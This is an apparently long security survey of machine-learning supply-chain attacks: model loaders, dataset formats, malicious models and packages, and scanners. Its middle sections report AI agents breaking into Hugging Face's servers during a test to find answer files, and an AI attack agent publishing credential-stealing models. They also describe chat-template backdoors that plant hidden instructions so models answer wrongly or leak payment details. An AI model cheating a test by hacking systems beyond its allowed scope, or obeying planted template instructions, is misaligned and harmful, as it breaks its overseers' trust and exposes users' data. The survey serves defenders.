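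The three fixes all use allowlists, and NeMo's is the most thorough. Since version 2.3.2, NeMo has checked that each name begins with an approved package, including names nested inside other settings. The name check isn't enough by itself, because a Python module usually gives access to everything it has imported, so a name that begins with "nemo" can still lead to the function that runs operating-system commands. NeMo therefore also looks up the object and checks that it is a subclass of an expected class or that it really comes from an approved module. Salesforce and the FlexTok team released their fixes in mid-2025.

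Hydra's developers added a warning to the documentation and wrote a denylist of dangerous functions, but the denylist had not been released as of January 2026. It compares names exactly, so it misses a forbidden function that an attacker reaches by a different name. They tell users in the documentation not to rely on the denylist alone.

Unit 42 had found no attacks using these flaws as of December 2025. In October, it had found that almost 50 of the more than 100 Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face relied on Hydra in some way. It did not report how many of those libraries pass settings from downloaded files to Hydra, so the number of vulnerable libraries could be much smaller.

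### Consent as a security boundary

In nearly all of these cases, text in a downloaded file influenced which code the library would import. The developers of NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok had not treated this as a question of trust. The developers of transformers, diffusers and vLLM let users choose whether to trust the code, but overlooked some of the ways the code could be loaded, so that choice was not always enforced.

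When `trust_remote_code` is off, it can reasonably count as a security boundary, because the library only has to block all outside code, whereas Keras's safe mode has to tell harmful functions from harmless ones. The 2026 flaws were failures to block outside code consistently, and the developers treated them as vulnerabilities and fixed them. Hugging Face released the fix for the kernel flaw within ten days of Pluto Security's report.

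However, new features keep creating new ways for a model to run code. Downloadable kernels and custom text generation both arrived in 2025, and each led to a flaw within months. Pluto Security concludes that people should treat loading a model as running code, whatever the flag's setting. That is sensible for a machine with valuable credentials. The flag is still useful, because when it is off an attacker needs an unpatched flaw rather than just a Python file.

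When the flag is on, the user can't permit the code that defines the model and forbid it to read files or use the network. Safety then depends on whether the user has good reason to trust the code, and many people who grant permission don't know what they are permitting. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions among developers about the flag and its PyTorch Hub equivalent. Some participants thought it allowed the library to load only descriptive information about a model, and others confused it with pinning a revision. People who ask for help online are probably more confused than average, and the researchers don't claim to know how common these mistakes are.

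The discussions also show that people often turn the flag on because the model won't load otherwise and the error message includes the setting to change. Some developers refuse, or can't use the flag because a company's hosting service or a public leaderboard forbids it. Developers frequently get round the requirement by copying the repository, editing the model's files by hand or altering the library. This may satisfy the rule, but unless they read the code first, they are still running a stranger's code, now without being asked for permission.

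Other developers ask Hugging Face to add a model's code to transformers. Users then no longer need the flag for that model, and the library's maintainers review the code before anyone runs it. This is practical for widely used architectures but does little for the thousands of less popular models, each with slightly different code. Other people are also least likely to have read the code for those models.

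## Datasets, recipes and notebooks as carriers

An attacker can reach a developer's machine through training recipes, notebooks and datasets as well as models. Developers download all of these, and the programs that open them can run code.

### From an error message to a Python program

An MLflow recipe is a folder containing Python files for the steps of a training job and a settings file, `recipe.yaml`. The settings file lists the steps and names the data column that the model should learn to predict. JFrog found that a script placed in this column name could run in the user's browser (CVE-2024-27132).

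To demonstrate it, JFrog took one of MLflow's sample recipes, which trains a model to tell red wine from white, and replaced the column name with a short script of the kind that web pages contain. When somebody runs the altered recipe, the following happens:

1. MLflow looks in the data for a column with that name and doesn't find one.
2. It stops with an error message that includes the name.
3. It puts the message into a small web page that reports the failure. It doesn't escape the message first, which would mean converting characters such as angle brackets into codes that a browser displays as ordinary text.
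4. If the user is working in a program that displays web pages, the browser takes the column name for part of the page and runs the script.

This type of flaw is called cross-site scripting. It does nothing in a plain text terminal, which has no browser to run the script. The consequences are much worse in JupyterLab, where many data scientists use MLflow.

JupyterLab doesn't isolate such a script from the rest of its page. A notebook consists of cells, which are boxes of code with the results underneath, and the page has buttons to add a cell and to run it. A script in the results can use both buttons, which gives the attacker arbitrary code execution.

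JupyterLab has some protection against malicious output. When a user opens somebody else's notebook, it removes scripts from the saved output until the user runs the cells. But it leaves scripts in the output of any cell the user has just run, which is how the MLflow error page appears.

Escaping the error message before it goes into the page fixes MLflow's part of the problem. JFrog also wrote a JupyterLab extension, jupyterlab-xssguard, to stop scripts in the output from gaining control of the notebook. The extension helps only people who install it, but it addresses a wider problem than the MLflow fix, because any library that displays untrusted text in a cell without escaping it can give an attacker the same opening.

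The flaw adds little risk for anyone who runs a stranger's recipe without reading its Python files, because those files already let the stranger run code. It matters more to users who read the Python files but only glance at the settings, or who combine someone else's settings with their own code. Running a stranger's notebook also means running the stranger's code, even if the software has no flaw.

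### Datasets with their own scripts

A dataset on the Hugging Face Hub could once include a loading script, a Python file that downloaded the raw data and arranged it in rows. Authors found this convenient because raw data comes in many layouts. The script ran on the user's machine with the user's permissions, much like the custom code that some authors publish with their models.

A dataset's script could also run on Hugging Face's machines. The Hub's dataset viewer displays the first rows of a dataset on its web page, so the company's servers have to load the data. In a forum thread, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, Hugging Face explained that it had turned the viewer off for datasets with scripts "because some people were abusing it". It advised authors to remove their scripts and upload the data in a supported format such as CSV or Parquet.

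Version 4.0.0 of the datasets library removed loading scripts and the `trust_remote_code` flag that permitted them. Hugging Face's issue list for the library shows that users were encountering the change by July 2025. Removing the scripts is a stronger protection than the flag in transformers, because the library no longer has to check whether the user has agreed to run the code.

The change also stopped some datasets from loading. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported the problem for GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and GAIA's maintainer replied that they hadn't had time to convert it. Another thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, suggests either loading a converted copy of that dataset from another account or going back to version 3.6.0 or earlier of the library.

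Going back to an older version restores support for every dataset's script, not just the one the user wants, and removes any security fixes made in newer versions. The converted copy is the better choice, although the user then has to trust whoever converted it.

### Templates and pickled arrays

A dataset without a script still needs a configuration that tells the library which files to load. The library reads these files with fsspec, a Python package that opens files the same way whether they are on a disk, a website or a cloud service.

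fsspec can also read a reference file, which describes how to assemble one large file from pieces of others. Such a description may repeat the same long address thousands of times. To keep it short, the author can write the address once as a template and fill in the parts that change. fsspec handles these templates with Jinja2, a template language that programmers mostly use to produce web pages.

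Jinja2 templates can contain expressions that look up parts of Python objects and call functions. Jinja2 has a sandbox that blocks dangerous expressions, but if a program doesn't use it, an attacker can get from a harmless object to a function that runs operating-system commands. This attack is called template injection. One of the Skops flaws worked in a similar way.

Version 2026.6.0 of fsspec (filesystem-spec) stopped processing templates in reference files by default, according to the package's changelog. A program can still turn this processing on. The risk to a user of the datasets library therefore depends partly on which version of fsspec is installed.

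Datasets can also contain pickles. NumPy normally stores an array as plain numbers, but it uses pickle for arrays that hold other Python objects, such as lists of different lengths. Since 2019, its loading function has refused such files unless the user turns on `allow_pickle`. Users who do so because a dataset's instructions call for it are loading a stranger's pickle with no restrictions.

The datasets library seems to give attackers little opportunity to exploit pickle. Its PyPI page lists CSV, JSON, Parquet, XML and several other formats, but not pickle. However, the list is incomplete, and it doesn't cover files that a developer downloads from the Hub and opens directly with NumPy.

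### Datasets that read the user's files

Some malicious datasets can steal data without running any code. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) describes a flaw in how the datasets library loads a folder of files, such as a collection of images. The folder can include a table that lists each file's name and some information about it. The library added each name to the folder's path without checking the result. As with the Weave and MLeap flaws, an attacker could use two dots in a name to leave the folder and make the library treat a private file on the user's computer as part of the dataset.

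The attacker can't see that file yet, but if the user saves the dataset or uploads it to the Hub, the library copies the file's contents into the new version. A developer who downloads a dataset, tidies it up and shares the result could publish their own access keys. The flaw affects versions up to 5.0.0 and has a severity score of 6.9 ("Medium"), which seems fair because the attack succeeds only if the victim shares the data.

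Files in HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets that Keras also used for its older models, can do something similar without relying on a programming error. An HDF5 file can state that its data is stored in another file, a feature called external raw storage. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, says in *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* that this feature dates from the first release, in November 1998. A program that opens such a file will read any local files the file refers to, provided the program has permission.

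The contents would usually stay on a laptop, but a server that opens strangers' datasets and displays the first rows to anyone who asks reveals the contents directly to the attacker.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

AI agents used this feature to attack Hugging Face's dataset service in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that a malicious dataset had run code on a processing worker, a program that prepares datasets for display. The disclosure listed two methods: a loader that ran remote code and a template injection in a dataset's configuration. At the time of publication, the company did not know whose agents they were.

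Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their ability to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's later technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, with some involvement from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies concluded that the agents had guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test and were trying to cheat by finding them.

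Hugging Face then published a detailed timeline that revised its first account. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary, in which the first method reads files and only the second runs code. Together with OpenAI's report, it gives this sequence:

1. On July 11, an agent published a dataset containing an HDF5 file that referred to files on the worker's own disk.
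2. The worker opened the dataset and returned the contents of those files as if they were rows of data. They included the worker's source code and its environment variables, which held passwords and access tokens.
3. An agent published a reference file with a malicious Jinja2 template, and a worker ran the operating-system command inside it.
4. The agents repeated the template attack and eventually ran code on 41 workers.

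According to the security company Elastic, the agent first tried to make the worker fetch credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, but an existing allowlist of web addresses blocked the request. The agent then turned to the worker's local files.

The template attack may also have been avoidable. Version numbers in fsspec give the year and month, so the release that turned templates off by default seems to have come out shortly before the intrusion. Hugging Face's workers were presumably using an older version or had turned templates on.

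The agents moved laterally from the workers into other systems. OpenAI says they obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the tests. The agents stored some of what they took in public repositories on the Hub. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) examined two of these and found a cloud credential that had been valid for several hours and a database credential with no expiry date. Anyone else who found the repositories at the time could also have taken the credentials.

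Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). The agents did alter one private code repository and propose merging the change, but OpenAI says it was never released.

### Whose flaw it was

Hugging Face closed both routes. Heber (2026), who directs The HDF Group, notes that Hugging Face closed the first by changing its own dataset-processing software, and that the HDF5 library didn't change.

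The HDF Group objects to calling this an HDF5 vulnerability. The files were valid, and the library followed its documentation. In the group's view, the service was a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. In a list of security findings published in September, The HDF Group (2026) rates the problem as critical but assigns responsibility for the fix to the application.

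This resembles the usual argument about pickle, that a documented feature isn't a flaw. It is also useful advice, since anyone who updated HDF5 in response to the incident would still be exposed. But few people expect a data file to read other files on their computer when they open it. The group accepts that a feature designed in 1998 for trusted scientific work is now used in services that take uploads from anyone, and it is working on a mode for untrusted files that would refuse external files by default.

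The HDF Group also writes that the incident involved no memory error in HDF5. That is true of external raw storage, but OpenAI's report describes a second HDF5 technique that made a worker return a small piece of neighbouring memory, which sounds like a memory error. OpenAI doesn't identify the software at fault. The HDF Group's September list has a separate entry, provisionally rated high, for malformed files that reach unsafe code in older versions of its library.

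### A client-side flaw on a server?

By the earlier tests, the Hugging Face intrusion was partly a client-side attack. A file carried the attack, and the agents gained the permissions of the program that opened it. A firewall around the workers would not have kept the file out, because the workers had to open datasets uploaded by the public. However, the agents started the interaction by uploading the dataset and then asking the service for its first rows.

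That last test is decisive, so this was a server-side attack, like uploading a malicious model through H2O's import page. Elastic's classification reflects the ambiguity, listing the agents' way in as both exploitation of a public-facing application and an AI supply-chain compromise.

Calling the attack server-side helps Hugging Face less than it would help most companies. The owner of a private model registry can restrict who connects, but a public hub has to accept files from strangers. Hugging Face's options are much like those of a developer with a laptop. It can limit what a file can make the loader do and what the loader can reach. The HDF Group recommends keeping credentials away from programs that process files. The agents' first dataset did so much damage because the worker's environment variables contained passwords and tokens.

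If a developer had loaded the same datasets on a laptop with equally vulnerable software, the attack would clearly have been client-side. The template could have run its command there too. The HDF5 file could have made the software read the developer's private files, but the agents would have needed another way to retrieve the contents.

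## Malicious models and packages found in public repositories

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 targeted files that the company held. Other attackers publish malicious models and packages to reach the people who download them. They often do this without exploiting a software flaw, by persuading someone to run the code or getting an installer to run it.

### The first malicious models

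JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* drew attention to the problem in early 2024, after JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when a user loaded them. According to an Ars Technica article reproduced by HITB (2024), most seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, and JFrog called only 10 "truly malicious". One opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's machine.

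Later that year, Zhao, Wang and colleagues described MalHug, a detector they had run for three months on a copy of Hugging Face's files at the Chinese company Ant Group. They found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts among more than 700,000 models and 170,000 datasets. Both studies counted files and found that malicious models were rare, but they did not measure how many people had loaded one.

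### An imitation of an OpenAI release

In 2026, somebody copied the page of Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had released, into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The copy even linked to OpenAI's own documentation. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker made one important change, which was to tell users to download the repository and run a start-up script. Plenty of genuine projects give the same instruction. On Windows, this is what followed:

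1. The script printed fake training output, so that it looked like an ordinary model loader.
2. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could switch to different malware by editing the text on that site, without touching the repository.
3. The command downloaded a second script, which asked for administrator rights and told Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the file it was about to run.
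4. The second script downloaded and started an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other secrets and sends them to the attacker.

The infostealer took saved browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord data, SSH keys and screenshots. It also took session cookies, which can let a thief into an account without the password or a second login step. The attack failed silently on macOS and Linux.

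The repository reached the top of the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that look computer-generated, such as a first and last name followed by digits. The high ranking probably still drew real users to the repository, because they browse the trending list. Nobody has published the number of people who ran the script.

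HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories under another account, and it fetched its command from the same address. The repositories dated from April 24, so the attacker had probably been active on the Hub for about two weeks when HiddenLayer found the imitation on May 7.

### Programs hidden at the end of model files

On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security site Malspark. Five contained malicious GGUF files, which users had downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, had published them.

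Both accounts advertised their models as "uncensored", meaning that somebody had altered them so that they would no longer refuse requests. The market for such models is large. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 of them in July. The original developers seldom publish these versions, so people who want one usually have to trust a stranger. Mir2k had also created twelve empty repositories named after models expected soon, presumably to be ready when users started searching for them.

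Mir2k's two models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each model file had a Windows program attached to the end. The start of a GGUF file lists the location of each tensor. Programs such as llama.cpp read only those parts and ignore anything after the last tensor, so the model works normally and the user sees no warning. Safetensors files can't carry extra data after the tensors, because the loader rejects a file whose tensors don't fill it exactly.

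The hidden program couldn't start by itself. The attacker uploaded the files on November 22 and 24 with harmless chat templates, then changed the templates on November 26, adding an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user copied and ran that line, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the hidden program and started it.

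That program was a remote access trojan, which lets an outsider control the machine. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from a German AI news site, reports that it stole browser passwords, targeted two cryptocurrency wallets, and could record keystrokes, the clipboard, the screen and the webcam. It also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle, and marked itself as a critical part of the system so that Windows crashed if the user tried to stop it.

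The three timdedid models, which had 482 downloads, carried the attack in their template rather than in a hidden program. They targeted people who run a model as an agent with permission to execute commands. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for the agent to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody knows what it would have done.

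Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. On that day KIberblick found an identical copy of a timdedid file on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

No one knows how many machines either attacker infected. People who downloaded Mir2k's files before November 26 have the trojan without the instruction that activates it, and those who downloaded them later still had to run a strange command. Five is also not the total number of malicious models on the Hub. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan examined 572,184 chat templates, whereas most earlier studies looked for malicious pickles and Python code.

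### How a chat template steers a model

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single piece of text a language model receives. The model has no built-in way to distinguish between speakers, so the template adds markers that separate the user's messages, the model's replies and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Most templates are written in Jinja2 and can include conditions. The program that runs the model applies the template before every reply, and users normally see the conversation but not the text the template produces.

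Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested how much an attacker could achieve by changing only a model's chat template, leaving the weights as they were. They added fewer than ten lines that checked the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase was present, the template put a hidden instruction at the beginning of the text, before the operator's system prompt. Otherwise it produced exactly the same text as the original template.

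A template that only adds text is doing its normal job. The harm comes from the model following the instructions in that text, so fixing the software that processes the template doesn't prevent it. In the template injection used against Hugging Face, by contrast, the template ran an operating-system command. An older flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python version of llama.cpp, also let templates run commands because the library didn't isolate them (CVE-2024-34359), but its developers fixed it.

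The researchers tested 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger phrase. For factual questions, the phrase was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. One model was asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son. It correctly answered the priesthood with the original template, but with the altered template and the trigger it answered medicine just as fluently.

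A second experiment tested whether an attacker could make the models include a chosen web address. A third used AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing whether outsiders can hijack AI agents that handle things like banking and travel.

| Test | Hidden instruction | Without an active trigger | With an active trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 models, factual questions | Give wrong answers | About 90% correct | 15% correct |
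| General questions | Include a visible web address | Never did | 90% did |
| General questions | Hide the address in an HTML comment | Never did | 81% did |
| General questions | Include the address in encoded form | Never did | 67% did |
| AgentDojo, Mistral-8B | Carry out the attacker's task | At most 0.8% | 61% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-OSS-20B | Carry out the attacker's task | At most 0.8% | 69% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-8B | Carry out the attacker's task | At most 0.8% | 19% |

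The attack worked about equally well in four programs for running models, including llama.cpp and Ollama. AgentDojo's own defence marks outside content so that the agent won't mistake it for instructions. This had no measurable effect because the defence inspects emails and web pages, while the template's text arrives in the system prompt.

Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on two widely used agents. In the first case, a shopping agent had to buy two items from a mock shop. The attack triggered when a card number and security code appeared in the conversation. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual.

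The second agent wrote software. When the user asked it to make a web application "production ready", it did the work but also inserted a link to the attacker's script, and it didn't mention the link when explaining its changes. The script ran in the browser of anyone who opened the finished application, so victims could include people who had never downloaded a model.

Developers train models to follow system prompts, and a model told to give wrong answers will usually do so, which makes the drop in accuracy less surprising. The experiment shows that whoever publishes the file can write part of that prompt without the user knowing. Models that were better at following instructions were also easier to exploit, though the researchers don't claim to have shown that one causes the other. In most of Qwen3-8B's failures, it either focused on the user's task or ran out of room for its reasoning,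 so its lower rate doesn't reflect caution.

The agent results come from models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and each demonstration with a real agent had only a few trials. They are weak evidence of how the much larger models that many companies use as agents would behave. The timdedid files may also be less dangerous than these results suggest, because their models had only 1.7 billion parameters and might not have been able to follow the instruction.

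*BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that classify text, which also uses the template to add an instruction to the system prompt. Fogel and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a popular program for running models locally. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

### Models published by an AI agent

In November 2026, an AI agent published credential-stealing models that used the older method of including Python code. JFrog described them in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup summarises.

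The first model was named llama-3.2-1b-tuned, as if it were a fine-tuned version of one of Meta's small Llama models. It contained no real weights, and its Python files ran only with `trust_remote_code` enabled. The agent had also put the same code in two pickle files and added a template that tried to run commands. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickle code and the sandboxed template processing in transformers blocks the commands, but other programs may be less strict.

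The code collected environment variables, any Kubernetes access token, and details of the machine and its GPUs. It then uploaded everything to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that lets its model servers contact Hugging Face might not notice such an upload, or might mistake it for normal activity.

Fourteen seconds after publishing this model, the agent ran it on its own machine and leaked secrets that included an OpenAI key, a database password, and a list of tasks showing that the agent was also running a phishing server. JFrog concluded that the agent was ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Criminals have also used ARTEX to steal credentials and the certificates that companies use to sign software, according to research by the security company Check Point reported in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*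 (Ofonagoro, 2026).

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights. Its code searched for folders and databases that seem to have belonged to one particular model-serving platform. JFrog knows of no other victim and hasn't identified the person directing the agent.

### Four ways to attack through a package

Malicious code in a package can often run without the victim choosing to run it. Some packages run a script during installation, and others run their code when a program imports them. A Python package can also add a `.pth` file to the user's Python installation. Python reads these files whenever it starts, so malicious code in one runs even if no program uses the package.

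The attacker still has to get the package onto the victim's machine. The table lists four ways to do this, with examples from machine learning.

| Route | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name imitation | Publishes a package whose name resembles a well-known one | deepseeek (2025) |
| Dependency confusion | Publishes a package with the same name as one that a project keeps elsewhere, so that the installer fetches the wrong one | torchtriton (2022) |
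| Stolen maintainer credentials | Releases a malicious version of a genuine package | LiteLLM (March 2026) |
| Compromised build system | Makes the project's own release process publish the malicious version | Ultralytics (2024), LiteLLM (October 2026) |

Attackers can imitate a well-known name without breaking into an existing project. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek was suddenly in the news, somebody published two PyPI packages named deepseeek and deepseekai. The packages collected environment variables from people who ran their commands. The security firm Positive Technologies reported them to PyPI, which removed them after about 200 downloads.

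Malicious packages can also attract users by offering something new. The package hermes-px claimed to give people private access to AI models by sending their requests through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. VPNCentral's *Trojanized PyPI package hermes-px steals AI prompts*, which draws on research by JFrog, reports that the package recorded users' prompts and the models' answers. Developers often paste source code and internal web addresses into prompts, and sometimes passwords.

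Dependency confusion exploits how installers choose between package sources. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, needed torchtriton, a package that PyTorch kept in its own index. In December 2022, somebody published a package with the same name on PyPI, and Python's installer gave it priority over the genuine one. People who installed a nightly build on Linux between December 25 and 30 could therefore have received the fake package.

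The package copied environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 other files from the user's home folder when a program imported it. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI so nobody else could claim the new name. A person who took responsibility said that it had been security research and that they had deleted the data, but victims could not verify either claim.

Ultralytics maintains a popular package for YOLO models. In December 2024, an attacker proposed changes to its code from branches whose names contained commands. The project's automated build system ran those commands, and two official releases then included a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The attacker soon published two more malicious releases, using a PyPI token that the project hadn't revoked.

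### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through one interface. Companies also run it as a central gateway for their staff. Either way, the machine running it likely holds paid access keys for several providers.

The March attack began with a different program, the vulnerability scanner Trivy, which many projects run in their build jobs. According to the security company Akamai, a criminal group called TeamPCP stole an access token through a misconfigured build process at Trivy and used it to alter 76 of the 77 published versions of the component that runs the scanner on GitHub. Any build job that then ran an altered version could expose its secrets to the group.

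Those secrets included the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, as PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains. On March 24, the group released two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Three days later it did the same with telnyx, a package for telephone services. As Datadog Security Labs points out, both packages were the real projects, so a user who checked the package's name would have found nothing wrong.

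The malware searched for credentials and files and sent them to the attackers. According to *26th March 2026* (Willison, 2026), one of the two versions contained a `.pth` start-up file. Developer Callum McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to confirm that the package was malicious and work out whom to tell, then reported it to PyPI.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 46 minutes and were downloaded 46,996 times, according to Daniel Hnyk's count from PyPI's public data, cited in *25th March 2026* (Willison, 2026). Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM. Of these, 88% would have allowed a malicious version to be installed, so someone installing one of them could have received the malware without having heard of LiteLLM.

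*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reports that malicious LiteLLM releases may also have exposed the credentials of hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. This figure and the one in the headline are estimates of potential exposure, and confirmed thefts could be far fewer. Australian police have charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP.

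### LiteLLM in October 2026

A second attack reached LiteLLM's users on October 21, this time through the project's own release system. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

1. On May 27, a LiteLLM employee accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running coding agents. The company removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the exposed keys, but it never revoked this one.
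2. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the tool. The tool held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account, which gave the attacker control of all the company's code.
3. The attacker ran build jobs designed to reveal other secrets and obtained the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system build LiteLLM from a malicious repository. This change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the requirement off.
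5. The attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

Normally the last step would have needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release updates more often. Wang adds that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule, though that would have been easier to notice.

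LiteLLM's official system built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), this version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the corresponding container images (ready-to-run copies of the software) were available for almost an hour longer.

According to KIberblick, the malware stole SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and tokens for AI development tools. It also took the providers' keys from a LiteLLM gateway's database, and on cloud machines it requested credentials from the metadata service. A second component installed a backdoor. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that both components ran every time Python started.

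Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals sometimes use such accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense.

By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by the release, and LiteLLM hadn't named the attacker. The total harm to users is therefore unknown, but this is one of the few campaigns with direct evidence that the attacker used what the malware stole.

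### Hugging Face as a delivery service

The js-logger-pack package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, looked like an ordinary tool for recording what a program does. Its visible code was harmless, but during installation it started a background script that downloaded malware for Windows, macOS or Linux from a public repository on the model hub Hugging Face, according to Satou (2026) in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*.

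The malware recorded keystrokes and the clipboard, and restarted after a reboot. On command, it could search the machine for credentials and wallets, or compress any folder and upload it to a private Hugging Face dataset controlled by the attacker. It could also end the victim's browser sessions so that it could record the victim retyping their passwords. It checked the same public repository for new versions of itself.

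Satou lists malicious versions from 1.1.0 to 1.1.27 but doesn't say how many victims there were. The package had no special connection with machine learning, and its operator seems to have used Hugging Face as free storage. This also makes the malware harder to block, because blocking the Hub would inconvenience a company's own machine learning developers.

Some attackers use the Hub only to host web pages. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes 3,501 Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories that advertised fake cheats for computer games. One of the installers contained a Windows infostealer. The campaign targeted gamers, so counting it as an attack on machine learning developers would greatly exaggerate the danger to those developers.

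### Why packages have done more damage

Packages have caused more documented harm than models so far. The two LiteLLM attacks led to about 96,000 downloads in two and a half hours, and in the second, the attacker was soon testing stolen credentials. The November GGUF models had 2,428 downloads over several days, and the AI agent's models had no known victims. Open-OSS/privacy-filter is harder to compare because it recorded 244,000 downloads, more than the two LiteLLM attacks combined, but HiddenLayer had good reason to think most weren't real.

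One explanation is that a package's code can start with little action from the user. It can run during installation or whenever Python runs, and a build job may install the newest version unattended overnight. In the 2026 model campaigns, by contrast, users had to run a script, paste in a command, give an agent permission to execute commands, or turn on the remote-code flag.

TeamPCP took over LiteLLM, a package that thousands of projects already used, whereas the publishers of the malicious models started with unknown repositories and had to attract visitors. LiteLLM was an especially good target because its users' machines were likely to hold valuable keys.

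Some of the difference may come from what researchers can see. PyPI publishes detailed download data, and several security companies analysed each LiteLLM release within days. Nobody has comparable information about what happens after a user loads a GGUF file at home. LiteLLM's download counts also include repeat installations by build jobs. But the evidence that attackers quickly used stolen credentials doesn't depend on download counts, and there is no similar evidence from the model campaigns.

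The gap could narrow if attackers began taking over popular models instead of publishing new ones. Malware like the malware found in LiteLLM might let them do this, since some developers' machines hold hub tokens with write access.

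## What model scanners detect and miss

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file, but its scanners often disagree. The label on a model's page means little unless the reader knows what each scanner looked for.

### Static and dynamic scanners

A static scanner inspects a file without loading it. Pickle files normally name the functions they import, so a scanner can list those names by reading the file's instructions. PickleScan, the open-source tool behind the Hub's pickle scans, compares the names with lists of safe and dangerous functions. The site then shows the imports beside the file and highlights suspicious ones, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, works similarly but also reads some Keras and TensorFlow formats. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, reconstructs the program inside the pickle before checking what it imports.

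A dynamic scanner loads the model in a controlled environment and watches what happens. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe one called ModelShield. It records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or uses the network. Loading a harmless model can produce thousands of these, so ModelShield has to work out which ones the model caused:

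1. It identifies the file's format and invents a suitable input, such as a random image for an image model.
2. It loads and runs the model in a separate process, and marks when each loading or prediction function starts.
3. A monitor inside the operating system records the system calls and links each one to the function that led to it, even if the model starts other processes.
4. ModelShield compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. Reading an SSH key doesn't match a pattern by itself, but reading the key and then sending data to an outside address does.

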